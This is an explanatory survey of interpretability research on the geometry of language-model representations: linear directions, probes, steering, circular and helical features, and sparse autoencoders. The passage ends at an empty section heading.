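A piece of string in a box takes up three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because one number, the distance along the string, is enough to locate any point on it. *Semantics in High-Dimensional Space* uses this example to argue that a semantic space may need many dimensions to hold all its neighbourhoods, while each neighbourhood needs far fewer.

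Researchers usually estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. Doubling the radius around a point takes in about four times as many neighbours on a flat sheet and about a million times as many in 20 dimensions, so the rate at which neighbours accumulate gives an estimate of the dimension. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) uses estimates of this general kind and reports that intrinsic dimension peaked at only about 19 to 22 in six small models whose vectors have 768 to 2,048 entries.

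Schulte and Rügamer give strong reasons not to take such figures literally. The usual estimators come out too low when the true dimension is high, and the error grows quickly as the dimension rises. The two also prove that the true intrinsic dimension can't increase from one layer to the next, because a layer can stretch or fold a curve but can't turn it into a surface. Yet the estimates normally rise through the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates instead reflect how evenly the variation is spread over different directions.

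Strictly speaking, the intrinsic dimension of a language model's vectors is zero, because there are only finitely many texts of a given length and any finite set of points has dimension zero. The same is true of a million dots drawn around a circle, so the vectors could still have a simple overall shape. A useful estimate of their dimension therefore has to specify the scale at which the points are examined.

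*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) shows how much the scale matters. In Qwen3-8B, the vectors for prepositions had a higher intrinsic dimension than those for nouns when the sample contained 25 words of each type, with 400 occurrences per word. In ordinary text, nouns seem to have the higher dimension, but that sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions.

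The reversal happens because the number of neighbours changes what the estimate describes. In a sample of 10,000 vectors with 100 occurrences of each noun, a vector's 50 nearest neighbours can all be the same noun in other sentences, so the estimate describes how a single word's vector varies with context. With 256 neighbours, most must be other nouns, so the estimate describes the space of nouns as a whole. The estimates for single words were lower, as expected from the string-in-a-box picture.

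In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, nearly all of a noun's closest neighbours were the same noun in different contexts, so words with similar meanings were further away. By the final layers, the share of neighbours that were the same noun had fallen to between 20% and 40% in the samples with the most varied nouns.

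## Are concepts directions in the space?

Programs like word2vec produce word vectors in which the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". If concepts in general worked this way, "female" and "French" would each be a direction that a program could add to any vector, and a semantic space would have a very simple structure.

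### King, man, woman, queen

Suppose a vector has one number for being a person, one for being female and one for being royal. "Man" is then (1, 0, 0), "woman" (1, 1, 0), "king" (1, 0, 1) and "queen" (1, 1, 1), and king − man + woman gives (1, 1, 1), the vector for "queen". With real word vectors, the result hardly ever matches a word's vector exactly, so the answer is the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the result.

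This method did well on a popular test that Mikolov and colleagues released in 2013. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of 75% for GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014. But more than half of the test's questions about meaning concerned countries and their capitals. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) built a broader test in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, with 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. Their own GloVe vectors scored 80.4% on the older test and 28.5% on the new one. A second set of vectors, which they built from word counts, got up to 79% of the questions on capitals right, but at most 25% on male and female pairs such as "actor" and "actress", and about 0% on animals and their shelters.

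Even the right answers are weaker evidence than they seem. Programs normally rule out the three words in the question as answers. When Linzen (2016) allowed them in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the word closest to the sum was the starting word ("king" in the example) in 93% of cases. The step is often so small that the sum stays near the starting word. For plurals, a program could get 70% right by ignoring the other pair and naming the starting word's nearest neighbour, and 45% by stepping in the opposite direction. But across the whole test, the full method got about 60% right and the nearest neighbour only 24%, so the step does carry some information.

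Some relations can't be represented by adding the same vector to every word. If adding one vector turned both "Chicago" and "Peoria" into "Illinois", the two cities would need identical vectors. In Linzen's test, accuracy on American cities and states fell from 69% to 17% when the task was to find the city instead of the state.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) offers an explanation for why the steps match. In its model, each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, which determine how often it occurs with every other word. Suppose being female makes a word five times as likely to occur near "her", whatever its other attributes. Taking logarithms turns multiplying by 5 into adding log 5, so the steps from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" both add log 5 to the entry for "her". The match comes from how each word occurs with the rest of the vocabulary,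 which explains why it persists even when researchers remove an analogy's own word pairs from the training text.

### Versions of the hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea from words to anything a network might represent, such as the language of a text or the mood of its writer. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues popularised the version in which neural networks represent features of their input as directions. Lee and colleagues counted 5 papers that used the term up to 2022 and 612 by the end of 2025, and found that researchers use it to mean different things.

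Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some features are. One counterexample is enough to refute the strong version, and researchers have found several, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in some models. No experiment can refute the weak version, because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't rule out that others are.

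Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative, partly because a network's behavior may reflect knowledge that the network doesn't explicitly represent. A chess program, for example, might contain no vector for the rule about how knights move, only circuits that together produce legal knight moves.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, divide the hypothesis according to what a researcher can do with a concept:

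- **Subspace:** the differences between matched pairs, such as queen − king and woman − man, all lie along one line.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of a vector's entries, can read the concept.
- **Intervention:** adding a vector changes the concept and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

Experiments can refute each of these claims for a particular concept. In Llama 2, Park and colleagues found directions for gender, plurals, translation and capitals, but not for the relation between a thing and its parts.

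They also proved how the three forms are connected in a model's final vector. Because the softmax depends only on differences between scores, the odds of two next tokens satisfy:

log(P(queen) ÷ P(king)) = x · (u_queen − u_king)

Here x is the final vector, u is a token's unembedding vector and the dot is the dot product. In the river example, "flooded" minus "lent" is (1, −1). Its dot product with the final vector, (2.34, 1.45), is 0.89, and *e* to the power of 0.89 gives the odds of 71:29 in favor of "flooded". So if queen − king and woman − man point the same way, their shared direction is automatically a linear probe for gender.

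The vector that changes gender can differ from the one that reads it. If the directions for gender and for English to French overlap, adding the gender direction to the final vector also makes French words more likely. To change gender alone, the added vector has to be perpendicular to the language direction, just as the probe for "cat" had to be perpendicular to "happy" in the example from Garg and colleagues. Park and colleagues showed that the reading vector and the changing vector coincide if one first stretches the space so that independent concepts, like gender and language, become perpendicular. They estimated this stretching from how the unembedding vectors vary across the vocabulary.

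### A network that plays Othello

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict legal moves using only lists of moves such as "A4", with no description of the board or the rules. They then trained probes to read the state of every square from the network's vectors.

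Linear probes for black, white and empty squares did poorly, while probes with a layer of neurons did well. It looked as though the network stored the board in a form that no single direction could capture. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then tried different labels on the same network. Their linear probes had to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"):

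| Probe | Accuracy in the lowest layer | Accuracy in the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, for black, white or empty | 62% | 75% |
| Non-linear, for black, white or empty | 63% | 99% |
| Linear, for mine, yours or empty | 91% | 99.6% |

Always guessing a square's most common state at that point in the game is right 62% of the time. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures for "mine" and "yours".

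The labels matter so much because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Discs labelled "mine" are black on black's turn, and those labelled "yours" are black on white's turn. On a graph with "mine" and "yours" on one axis and the player to move on the other, the black discs therefore sit at two opposite corners of a square and the white discs at the other two. A straight line can separate "mine" from "yours", but not black from white. Using "mine" and "yours" would also simplify the network's task, because the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players.

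### Decoding, use and direction

Decoding a property from a model's vectors doesn't show that the model uses it, and neither decoding nor use shows that the model stores it as one direction. In the Othello research, the first two findings came before the third. Li and colleagues decoded the board with non-linear probes and showed that the network used it, but they didn't find a direction. When they altered the vectors until the probe decoded a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board, even for boards that no legal game could produce.

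Nanda and colleagues made the same kind of change by addition. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square at every layer. In 1,000 test cases, they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the addition and 0.10 with it. The earlier, more complicated method left 0.12, so one can't tell from an intervention's success alone whether the underlying representation is linear.

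The board directions don't account for everything the network does. Late in a game, it often got the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it got the board right, which would be impossible if it always worked out the moves from the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suspect it also has shortcuts for boards that are nearly full. Changing the board directions still worked in these positions, leaving an average of 0.11 errors, so the network probably uses both methods.

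### Checking the probe

A probe is a trained program, so it can learn things that the model's vectors don't represent in any useful sense. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers can fit almost any labelling of 4,000 examples, including one based on coin flips. Testing the probe on new examples usually exposes this. However, if the same words appear in the training and test examples, the probe may pass the test by memorising a label for each word.

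John Hewitt and Percy Liang therefore proposed in 2019 that researchers also train a probe on random labels. Only the probe's extra accuracy on the real labels then counts as evidence about the model. Lee and colleagues describe a related test by Zhijin Guo and colleagues (2025), who shuffled which attributes, such as gender, age and occupation, went with which vectors. The real pairings fitted a linear pattern better than the shuffled ones.

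Probing an untrained network checks how much a probe can get from the input and the architecture alone. The probe may still find something, because random weights pass on information about the input tokens. For Othello, Nanda and colleagues' probes scored only 34% to 37% on an untrained network, so the high scores on the trained network depend on what it learned in training.

Even if a probe passes these controls, the model may not use the property. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, warns that linear probes often find features with no causal role in the model. Probes can also pick up other features that tend to occur with a concept. For instance, if the French texts used to train a probe for French were mostly about men, the probe might partly measure gender. When a linear probe fails, the information may still be there, as with the black and white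 discs.

### Steering a language model

Steering means adding a vector to a model's internal vectors to change its behaviour. Researchers usually run the model on pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as whether an answer flatters the user. They average the internal vectors for each kind of text, subtract one average from the other, and add the difference to the residual stream while the model generates text.

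Isha Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried steering on six behaviours, including refusal, flattery and pessimism. Lee and colleagues reported that steering worked best at the 15th layer of a 28-layer model. For other behaviours, steering is unreliable, and Daniel Tan and colleagues (2024) found that some hardly responded at all. Even when a steering vector works on average, it can do nothing on some prompts and have the opposite effect on others. Adding a larger multiple of the vector can also make the text worse.

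Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the causes of unreliable steering using 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, with Llama 2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model. Steering was more reliable when the differences within the training pairs pointed in similar directions. If two pairs have the differences (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), their average has a cosine of 0.95 with each, so a single vector describes both well. If the differences are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), the cosine is only 0.45. Steering also worked better when the examples with and without the behaviour formed clearly separate groups along the steering direction. Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

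Successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction. Braun compared steering vectors produced from seven styles of training prompt and found that they pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. This can happen because later layers respond only to some parts of the added vector. If a behaviour depends only on the vector's first entry, adding (1, 0) has the same effect on it as adding (1, 5).

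### Where the evidence is weaker

The proofs by Park and colleagues apply only to the final vector, because they depend on the formula that turns that vector into probabilities. A vector in a middle layer still has to pass through more attention and MLP layers, whose outputs needn't change in proportion to what is added to the vector. Yet nobody has explained why, as Lee and colleagues point out, experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, while several of the known curved representations are in the last layer.

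Right angles are also poor evidence that a model represents two concepts separately. Park and colleagues found that the directions for independent concepts were nearly perpendicular after the stretching described above, as their theory predicts. But random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too. Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that such patterns occur "practically everywhere, even at places they should not". The stretching can itself make random vectors nearly perpendicular.

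Linear structure also seems to depend on how often a fact occurs in the training text. Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested whether one matrix W and one vector b could turn a model's vector for any country into the vector for its capital, and did the same for other relations:

object = W × subject + b

This is a looser kind of linearity than adding a direction, since the matrix can also rotate and stretch the vector. According to Lee and colleagues, the formula worked for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training text, such as countries and capitals. It failed for rarer combinations, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found the same contrast in models that had learned both kinds of fact well. A model can therefore learn a relation without representing it linearly. The link between frequency and linearity is so far only a correlation.

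### Which model, which layer, which feature?

Lee and colleagues argue that "Is the linear representation hypothesis true?" isn't a well-defined question. A testable claim has to specify a model, a layer, a feature, a dataset and a maximum error, and whether the layer merely represents the feature or the model uses that representation. One such claim is that a linear probe on the later layers of the Othello network can classify squares as mine, yours or empty with less than 1% error on 1,000 new games. This claim is true, but it would be false if the probe had to classify squares as black, white or empty.

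The disadvantage is that each result then covers very little. Evidence that "king" and "queen" differ along a gender direction doesn't show that the same direction explains gender bias in sentences about nurses, and researchers have to repeat the tests on every new model. But the failures on broader analogy tests and the unreliability of steering suggest that wider claims would often be wrong.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) add, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, that researchers should specify which changes to the vectors only change how the model is described. In a standard attention head, you can double the first entry of every query and halve the first entry of every key without changing any scores or the model's behavior. But the cosine between the queries (1, 1) and (0, 2) falls from 0.71 to 0.45, so that cosine can't be a fact about what the model does. Rescaling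 the queries and keys this way doesn't change the residual stream, so it gives no reason to distrust cosines there.

Such changes also affect probes and steering vectors differently. If you doubled the first entry of every vector in a layer, you would have to double a steering vector's first entry too, but halve a probe's to keep its reading the same. Yao and colleagues therefore treat them as different mathematical objects, and evidence that one exists needn't support claims about the other.

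### Separating straight from curved

A vector might combine some concepts that are directions with others that lie on curves. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate them. It treats a layer's vectors as points on a surface that may be partly flat and partly curved. The tangent space at each point is made up of the directions in which a vector can move while staying on the surface, like a flat board resting against a ball.

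If a concept is a direction, making it stronger moves the vector along that direction, so the concept's contribution lies within the tangent space. On a circle centred on zero, however, the arrow from zero to a point is perpendicular to the direction in which the point can move. For example, in the vector (3, 0, 1), 3 could be the strength of a linear concept and the other two numbers a position on a circle. The vector can move along (1, 0, 0) as the concept changes strength, or along (0, 1, 0) around the circle. Keeping only the part of the vector that lies along these two directions leaves (3, 0, 0), which preserves the strength of the linear concept but loses the position on the circle.

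Mackey and colleagues first tried this on a small network that had learned to copy a list of eight numbers and to do addition that wraps around at 53, as a clock wraps around at 12. The network used circles for the addition. Keeping only the tangent part of its vectors left the copying almost intact but reduced the addition to chance, while keeping only the remainder preserved the addition but ruined the copying.

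They then applied the Jacobian lens to each part in three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the tangent part gave readings at least as good as the whole vector's on all six sets of tests. In OLMo-2 7B and Llama-3.2 3B, it also did at least as well on typing errors, word associations, multilingual prompts and poetry. But on arithmetic, OLMo's readings improved when only the non-tangent part remained, while Llama's got worse when either part was removed.

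Most of what the lens could read seems to be stored roughly as directions, with arithmetic as a partial exception. But the lens is a linear readout, which probably favours information stored that way. The method also relies on an estimate of the tangent space, and if a curve isn't a circle centred on zero, part of it can end up in the supposedly linear component.

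## Why do months form a circle and numbers a curve?

A single direction works well for a property that only gets stronger or weaker, but poorly for the months, because December is as close to January as June is to July. In several language models, the vectors for the months lie on a circle in calendar order, while those for numbers and years lie on curves. Researchers call such a curve or surface a manifold. These shapes are evidence against the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis.

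| Property | Shape | Models | Did an intervention show use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days and months | Circle | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Yes, in Mistral and Llama |
| Whole numbers | Spiral | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B | Yes, for addition |
| Years of the 20th century | Open loop | GPT-2 small | Not shown |
| Latitude and longitude | Linear probes can read them | Llama 2, Pythia | Not shown by the probes |
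| Characters so far in a line | Twisting curve | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes |

### A circle for the calendar

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such shapes with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions, then plotted the vectors that each group could rebuild. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2 small, they found one for the weekdays, one for the months and one for the years of the 20th century, each in order around a circle. They found few other shapes they could interpret, and they don't know why.

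The two coordinates of a point on a circle depend on each other. On a circle of radius 1, if the first is 1, the second has to be 0. Engels and colleagues therefore count a feature as truly multi-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. By their definition, latitude and longitude could be two separate features, while a month's position on its circle is a single feature.

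To test whether models use the circles, the team gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. The researchers then replaced the vector at "Monday" with an average vector, changed only to give it another day's position on the circle. If that day was Thursday, the answer should move towards "Saturday". In early layers, this worked almost as well as copying the whole vector from a prompt about the other day.

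GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions right, about as many as it would by guessing. So having the circles evidently isn't enough for a model to do calendar arithmetic.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

If the weekday circle represents time continuously, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should correspond to a time, perhaps midnight. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, whose representation of "very late on Monday" was slightly closer to Tuesday than its representation of "very early on Monday" was.

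Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The researchers also pushed the weekday's vector halfway towards the next day in prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. An equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours, so the model stores the time of day mainly outside the circle.

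The gaps between days stay empty even when the text leaves the day uncertain. With "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the vector moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed on the line from the centre to one of the two days. When the team moved a vector around the circle at a steady speed in layer 2, the model's output changed in seven steps, barely changing near each day and changing rapidly in between. The same movement in layer 28, close to the output, changed the output more smoothly, which may explain why earlier researchers took the circle to be continuous.

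Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days of the week are seven separate states that happen to form a ring. Language has only seven names for days, so a property that varies continuously, such as colour, might behave differently.

To test how context affects the ring, they also put each of the seven days at the end of the same web page excerpts. The preceding text mostly moved all seven vectors together and left their arrangement intact. Context can therefore move a day's vector a long way without changing its position relative to the other days.

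### Spirals and maps

Whole numbers have a more complicated shape. According to *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found in 2025 that the vectors for numbers in three mid-sized models fit a generalised spiral. Its coordinates are the number itself and its position on several circles:

*n* → (*n*, cos(360° × *n* ÷ T), sin(360° × *n* ÷ T)), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

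On the circle with T = 10, each step of 1 is 36 degrees, so 7, 17 and 27 share a position, which gives their last digit. Adding numbers then corresponds to adding angles. The number 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Their sum is 432 degrees, a full turn plus 72, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. The circle with T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the one with T = 100 gives a rough position within each hundred. Kantamneni and Tegmark copied parts of vectors between prompts and confirmed that the spiral contributes to addition and subtraction.

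The best-known evidence for places comes from linear probes. In a study listed by Lee and colleagues, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used such probes to read the latitude and longitude of places, and the release dates of books, from the vectors of Llama 2 and Pythia models. The probes improved up to about halfway through the layers and then levelled off.

Some models also seem to have a map of the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, tested open models with about 100 billion parameters and decoded the positions of objects in the sky from most of them. At best, the typical error was 12 to 21 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for a random guess. Berdnikov and Liokumovich also checked that a flat map couldn't explain the result. As with the latitude probes, this doesn't show that the models use the map.

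### Four seasons at the corners of a square

Why should a network that only learns to predict text arrange months in a circle? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from how often words occur together. They start with programs like word2vec, which choose vectors so that the dot product of two words roughly matches this quantity:

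log(how often the two words occur together ÷ how often they would by chance)

In Wikipedia, this quantity depends mainly on the interval between two months. January and March score about the same as June and August, because both pairs are two months apart. Karkada and colleagues prove that if only the interval matters and the vectors have enough dimensions, the vectors' coordinates must be sines and cosines.

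Four seasons are enough to see why. Suppose each season has a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0 with the opposite season. For winter, the four values are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which average 0.5, and the average is the same for every season. The four vectors therefore share a common part that adds 0.5 to every dot product. Subtracting it leaves:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
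|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Summer | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A vector's dot product with itself is its length squared, so every arrow has length √0.5, or about 0.71. Neighbouring seasons have a dot product of 0, so their arrows are at right angles. Opposite seasons have a dot product of −0.5, the lowest possible for arrows of this length, so their arrows point in opposite directions. The tips of the arrows must therefore form a square, with winter at (0.71, 0), spring at (0, 0.71), summer at (−0.71, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.71). If we number the seasons from 0 to 3, season *n* is at (0.71 cos 90*n*°, 0.71 sin 90*n*°).

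The same reasoning works for twelve months. Moving every month one place along the calendar leaves all the dot products unchanged, so it must amount to rotating the whole set of vectors. Coordinates that turn by a fixed angle at each step are cosines and sines:

month *m* = (a₁ cos 30*m*°, a₁ sin 30*m*°, a₂ cos 60*m*°, a₂ sin 60*m*°, …)

The first pair completes one cycle a year, the second completes two, and so on. If months become steadily less similar as the interval between them grows, a₁ is the largest of these sizes. A plot of the two main directions then shows a circle, and the faster waves add ripples in other directions.

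Years don't wrap around, so their curve has two ends. The first coordinate roughly separates early years from late ones, and the second separates the middle of the period from both ends. Plotted together, the two coordinates form an open loop.

The derivation also explains how a linear probe can read a year or a latitude from a curved arrangement. The probe computes a weighted sum, which can combine enough waves to approximate a straight line. The success of the latitude probes therefore doesn't mean that the model stores a flat map.

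Karkada and colleagues proved these results only for word2vec-style vectors, which are learned without attention. But the predicted shapes also closely matched those in the internal vectors of large language models, so the same statistics probably shape those vectors too.

### Why the circle survives missing data

One might expect the circle to disappear if no text ever mentioned two months together. Karkada and colleagues tested this by deleting all the month-to-month entries from a table of how often 25,000 words occurred together in Wikipedia. They then computed vectors with 1,000 entries each. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (The plot left out "May", which is also a verb.)

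The circle survives because many other words carry information about the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more often with "August". December and January end up close together because they occur with similar words, even if they never occur with each other. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to put the months in order, whereas the words "one" to "seventeen" did not help. The missing entries matter less when the vocabulary contains more seasonal words.

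A language model can also use context to make the circle clearer. When a prompt made it clear that "May" was a month, the arrangement of the month vectors became more circular from layer to layer. Statistics about pairs of words can't explain this change, because it depends on the particular sentence.

### Counting characters in a line

The most detailed account of a model computing with a curve is about line breaks rather than word meanings. Lines in emails, source code and court rulings often break at a fixed width. To predict those breaks, a model has to compare the space left on the line with the length of the next word, even though it receives tokens rather than characters.

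*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line. In the paper's main example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. "Tin" would fit, but the next word is "aluminum", which would not, so the model has to start a new line.

The team averaged the vectors from the model's early layers for each character count from 1 to 150. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variation among these averages, which formed a twisting curve. A linear probe could also predict the count almost perfectly, and from that result alone, the count would have seemed to lie along a single direction.

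Interventions showed that the model uses these six dimensions. Removing them from an early layer made its predictions substantially worse only where the next token was a line break. By replacing the representation of the current count with the average representation of another count, the researchers could change whether the model started a new line before "aluminum".

To estimate the remaining space, the model compares the number of characters so far on the line with the line width, which it records at earlier line breaks. Certain attention heads twist the count's curve relative to the width's curve. In a simplified version, each character turns an arrow by 2 degrees, and the head turns the count's arrow another 10 degrees. A width of 50 is at 100 degrees. At 20 characters, the count's arrow is at 50 degrees, and the cosine of the angle between it and the width's arrow is 0.64. At 45 characters,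 the arrows line up and the cosine is 1, so the head attends most to the earlier line break when five characters remain. The same head works for a width of 80, where the arrows line up at 75 characters.

If the counts lay on a straight line, the dot product of a count and the line width would be the count times the width, which keeps growing instead of peaking near the end of the line of text. A straight line would also need very long vectors to keep 150 counts clearly apart, and normalisation removes differences in length.

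A single attention head can't precisely measure the space left on a line. One head, for example, gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, so Haiku adds the outputs of several heads that peak at different distances, and the sum distinguishes the two cases. Later layers represent the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

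This account led the team to a way of fooling the model. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. When the team inserted "@@" into the aluminium example without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it as well as to the real line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line. The team also tried 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect, and the few that badly disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code or separators. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more, as one would expect if those heads do the counting.

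### Removing the right helix

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, November 2026) looked for the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B. The average vectors for different character counts again formed a helix, this time in three main directions. Removing those directions raised the model's error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters on lines 150 characters wide.

The team also defined a helix with three linear probes, two for a position on a circle and one for the count itself. Removing their three directions had little effect within the usual range of up to 150 characters but did more harm on longer lines. Copying a neater version of this helix from a retrained model into the original reduced the average error only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters.

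These results are compatible with the findings on Claude, since they concern a different model and the main directions did matter. But they show that a model doesn't necessarily rely on the directions from which a researcher can read a helix. One likely reason is that a feature's best probe can differ from its vector, as with "cat" and "happy" earlier. Removing the direction of the "cat" probe, (1, −0.75), from the "cat" vector, (1, 0), leaves (0.36, 0.48), so a later layer could still detect "cat".

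Even the calendar circle may have a smaller role than it first seemed. Todd and colleagues describe work by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is four months after June?" largely by ordinary addition. It treats June as 6 and adds 4 to get 10, using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. This can fit with Engels and colleagues' interventions, which changed the month's own vector in early layers. Later layers might use the calendar circle to identify the month in the question and the number circles to compute the sum.

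*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that a language model compares two numbers using linear representations, even though its vectors for numbers also lie on a curve. Word statistics can produce a circle or a curve on their own, so a model may have the shape without using it. Only an intervention on a particular task can show that the model uses the shape in its computation, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it breaks a line of text.

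## Are the building blocks neurons or learned features?

Researchers found the calendar circles in GPT-2 using a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of directions. They used such dictionaries because individual neurons seemed too confusing to interpret. In late 2026, several groups argued that most neurons can be interpreted after all. If so, researchers may often be able to do without the dictionaries, and some of the best-known evidence for superposition has another explanation.

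### One neuron, several jobs

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) described one in a small language model that was active on academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text. Most neurons seemed to be polysemantic. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, only 5,203 of these explanations (1.7%) captured more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity.

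Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, was the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, but they can also occur without it. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and French text produces the activations (1, 1) while legal text produces (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both, even though the two features are perpendicular and don't outnumber the neurons.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) offers more direct evidence from language models. It limited its probes to a few neurons each to measure how widely a model spreads a feature. One neuron responded to French text and little else, while another responded to six unrelated phrases. In early layers, small groups of neurons like the second seemed to identify phrases together. For instance, if one neuron fires on "social security" and "prime factors", and another on "social security" and "blood pressure",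 only "social security" activates both.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers run a language model on a large amount of text and record its vectors at one layer. The model's own weights stay fixed. In the basic form, which *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) sets out, the autoencoder turns each vector h into a list of strengths z, then uses the strengths to rebuild h:

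z = f(W_e h + b_e)

rebuilt h = W_d z + b_d

The function f usually replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the matrix W_d is one dictionary entry, a direction in the model's space, and z contains the amount of each entry to add. There are many more entries than dimensions. A common training objective is to minimise

(squared distance between h and rebuilt h) + λ × (sum of the strengths)

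The first term rewards accuracy. The second penalizes using many entries at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths. Without such a limit, the autoencoder could copy the vector number by number, and its entries would be no easier to interpret than the original axes.

Suppose the dictionary entries are the three arrows from the earlier superposition example, with the first at (1, 0) and the second at (−0.5, 0.87). When those two features are active together, the model's vector is their sum, (0.5, 0.87). If the strengths are dot products, both are 0.5, as before, so the rebuilt vector is (0.25, 0.43). The autoencoder has picked the right entries, but the rebuilt vector is half as long as the original.

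Researchers don't specify what the autoencoder's entries should represent. To interpret an entry, they look at the texts in which it is strongest and guess what those texts have in common, or they add the entry to the model's vectors and see how the output changes.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

Anthropic's 2023 study and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* both reported that, in small models, dictionary entries were easier to interpret than neurons. Anthropic (2024) then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chatbot model, and extracted millions of features. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers fixed this feature's strength at ten times its highest observed value, Claude described itself as the bridge.

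A commenter on *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* noted that the bridge feature's neighbours in the dictionary mostly concerned other things in San Francisco and California, so the local geometry reflected meaning. Changing a vector along the feature's direction also changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

The demonstration is weaker evidence that the dictionary divides the space the way the model does, because a quite different direction might have worked about as well, as with Braun's steering vectors.

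### Problems with the dictionaries

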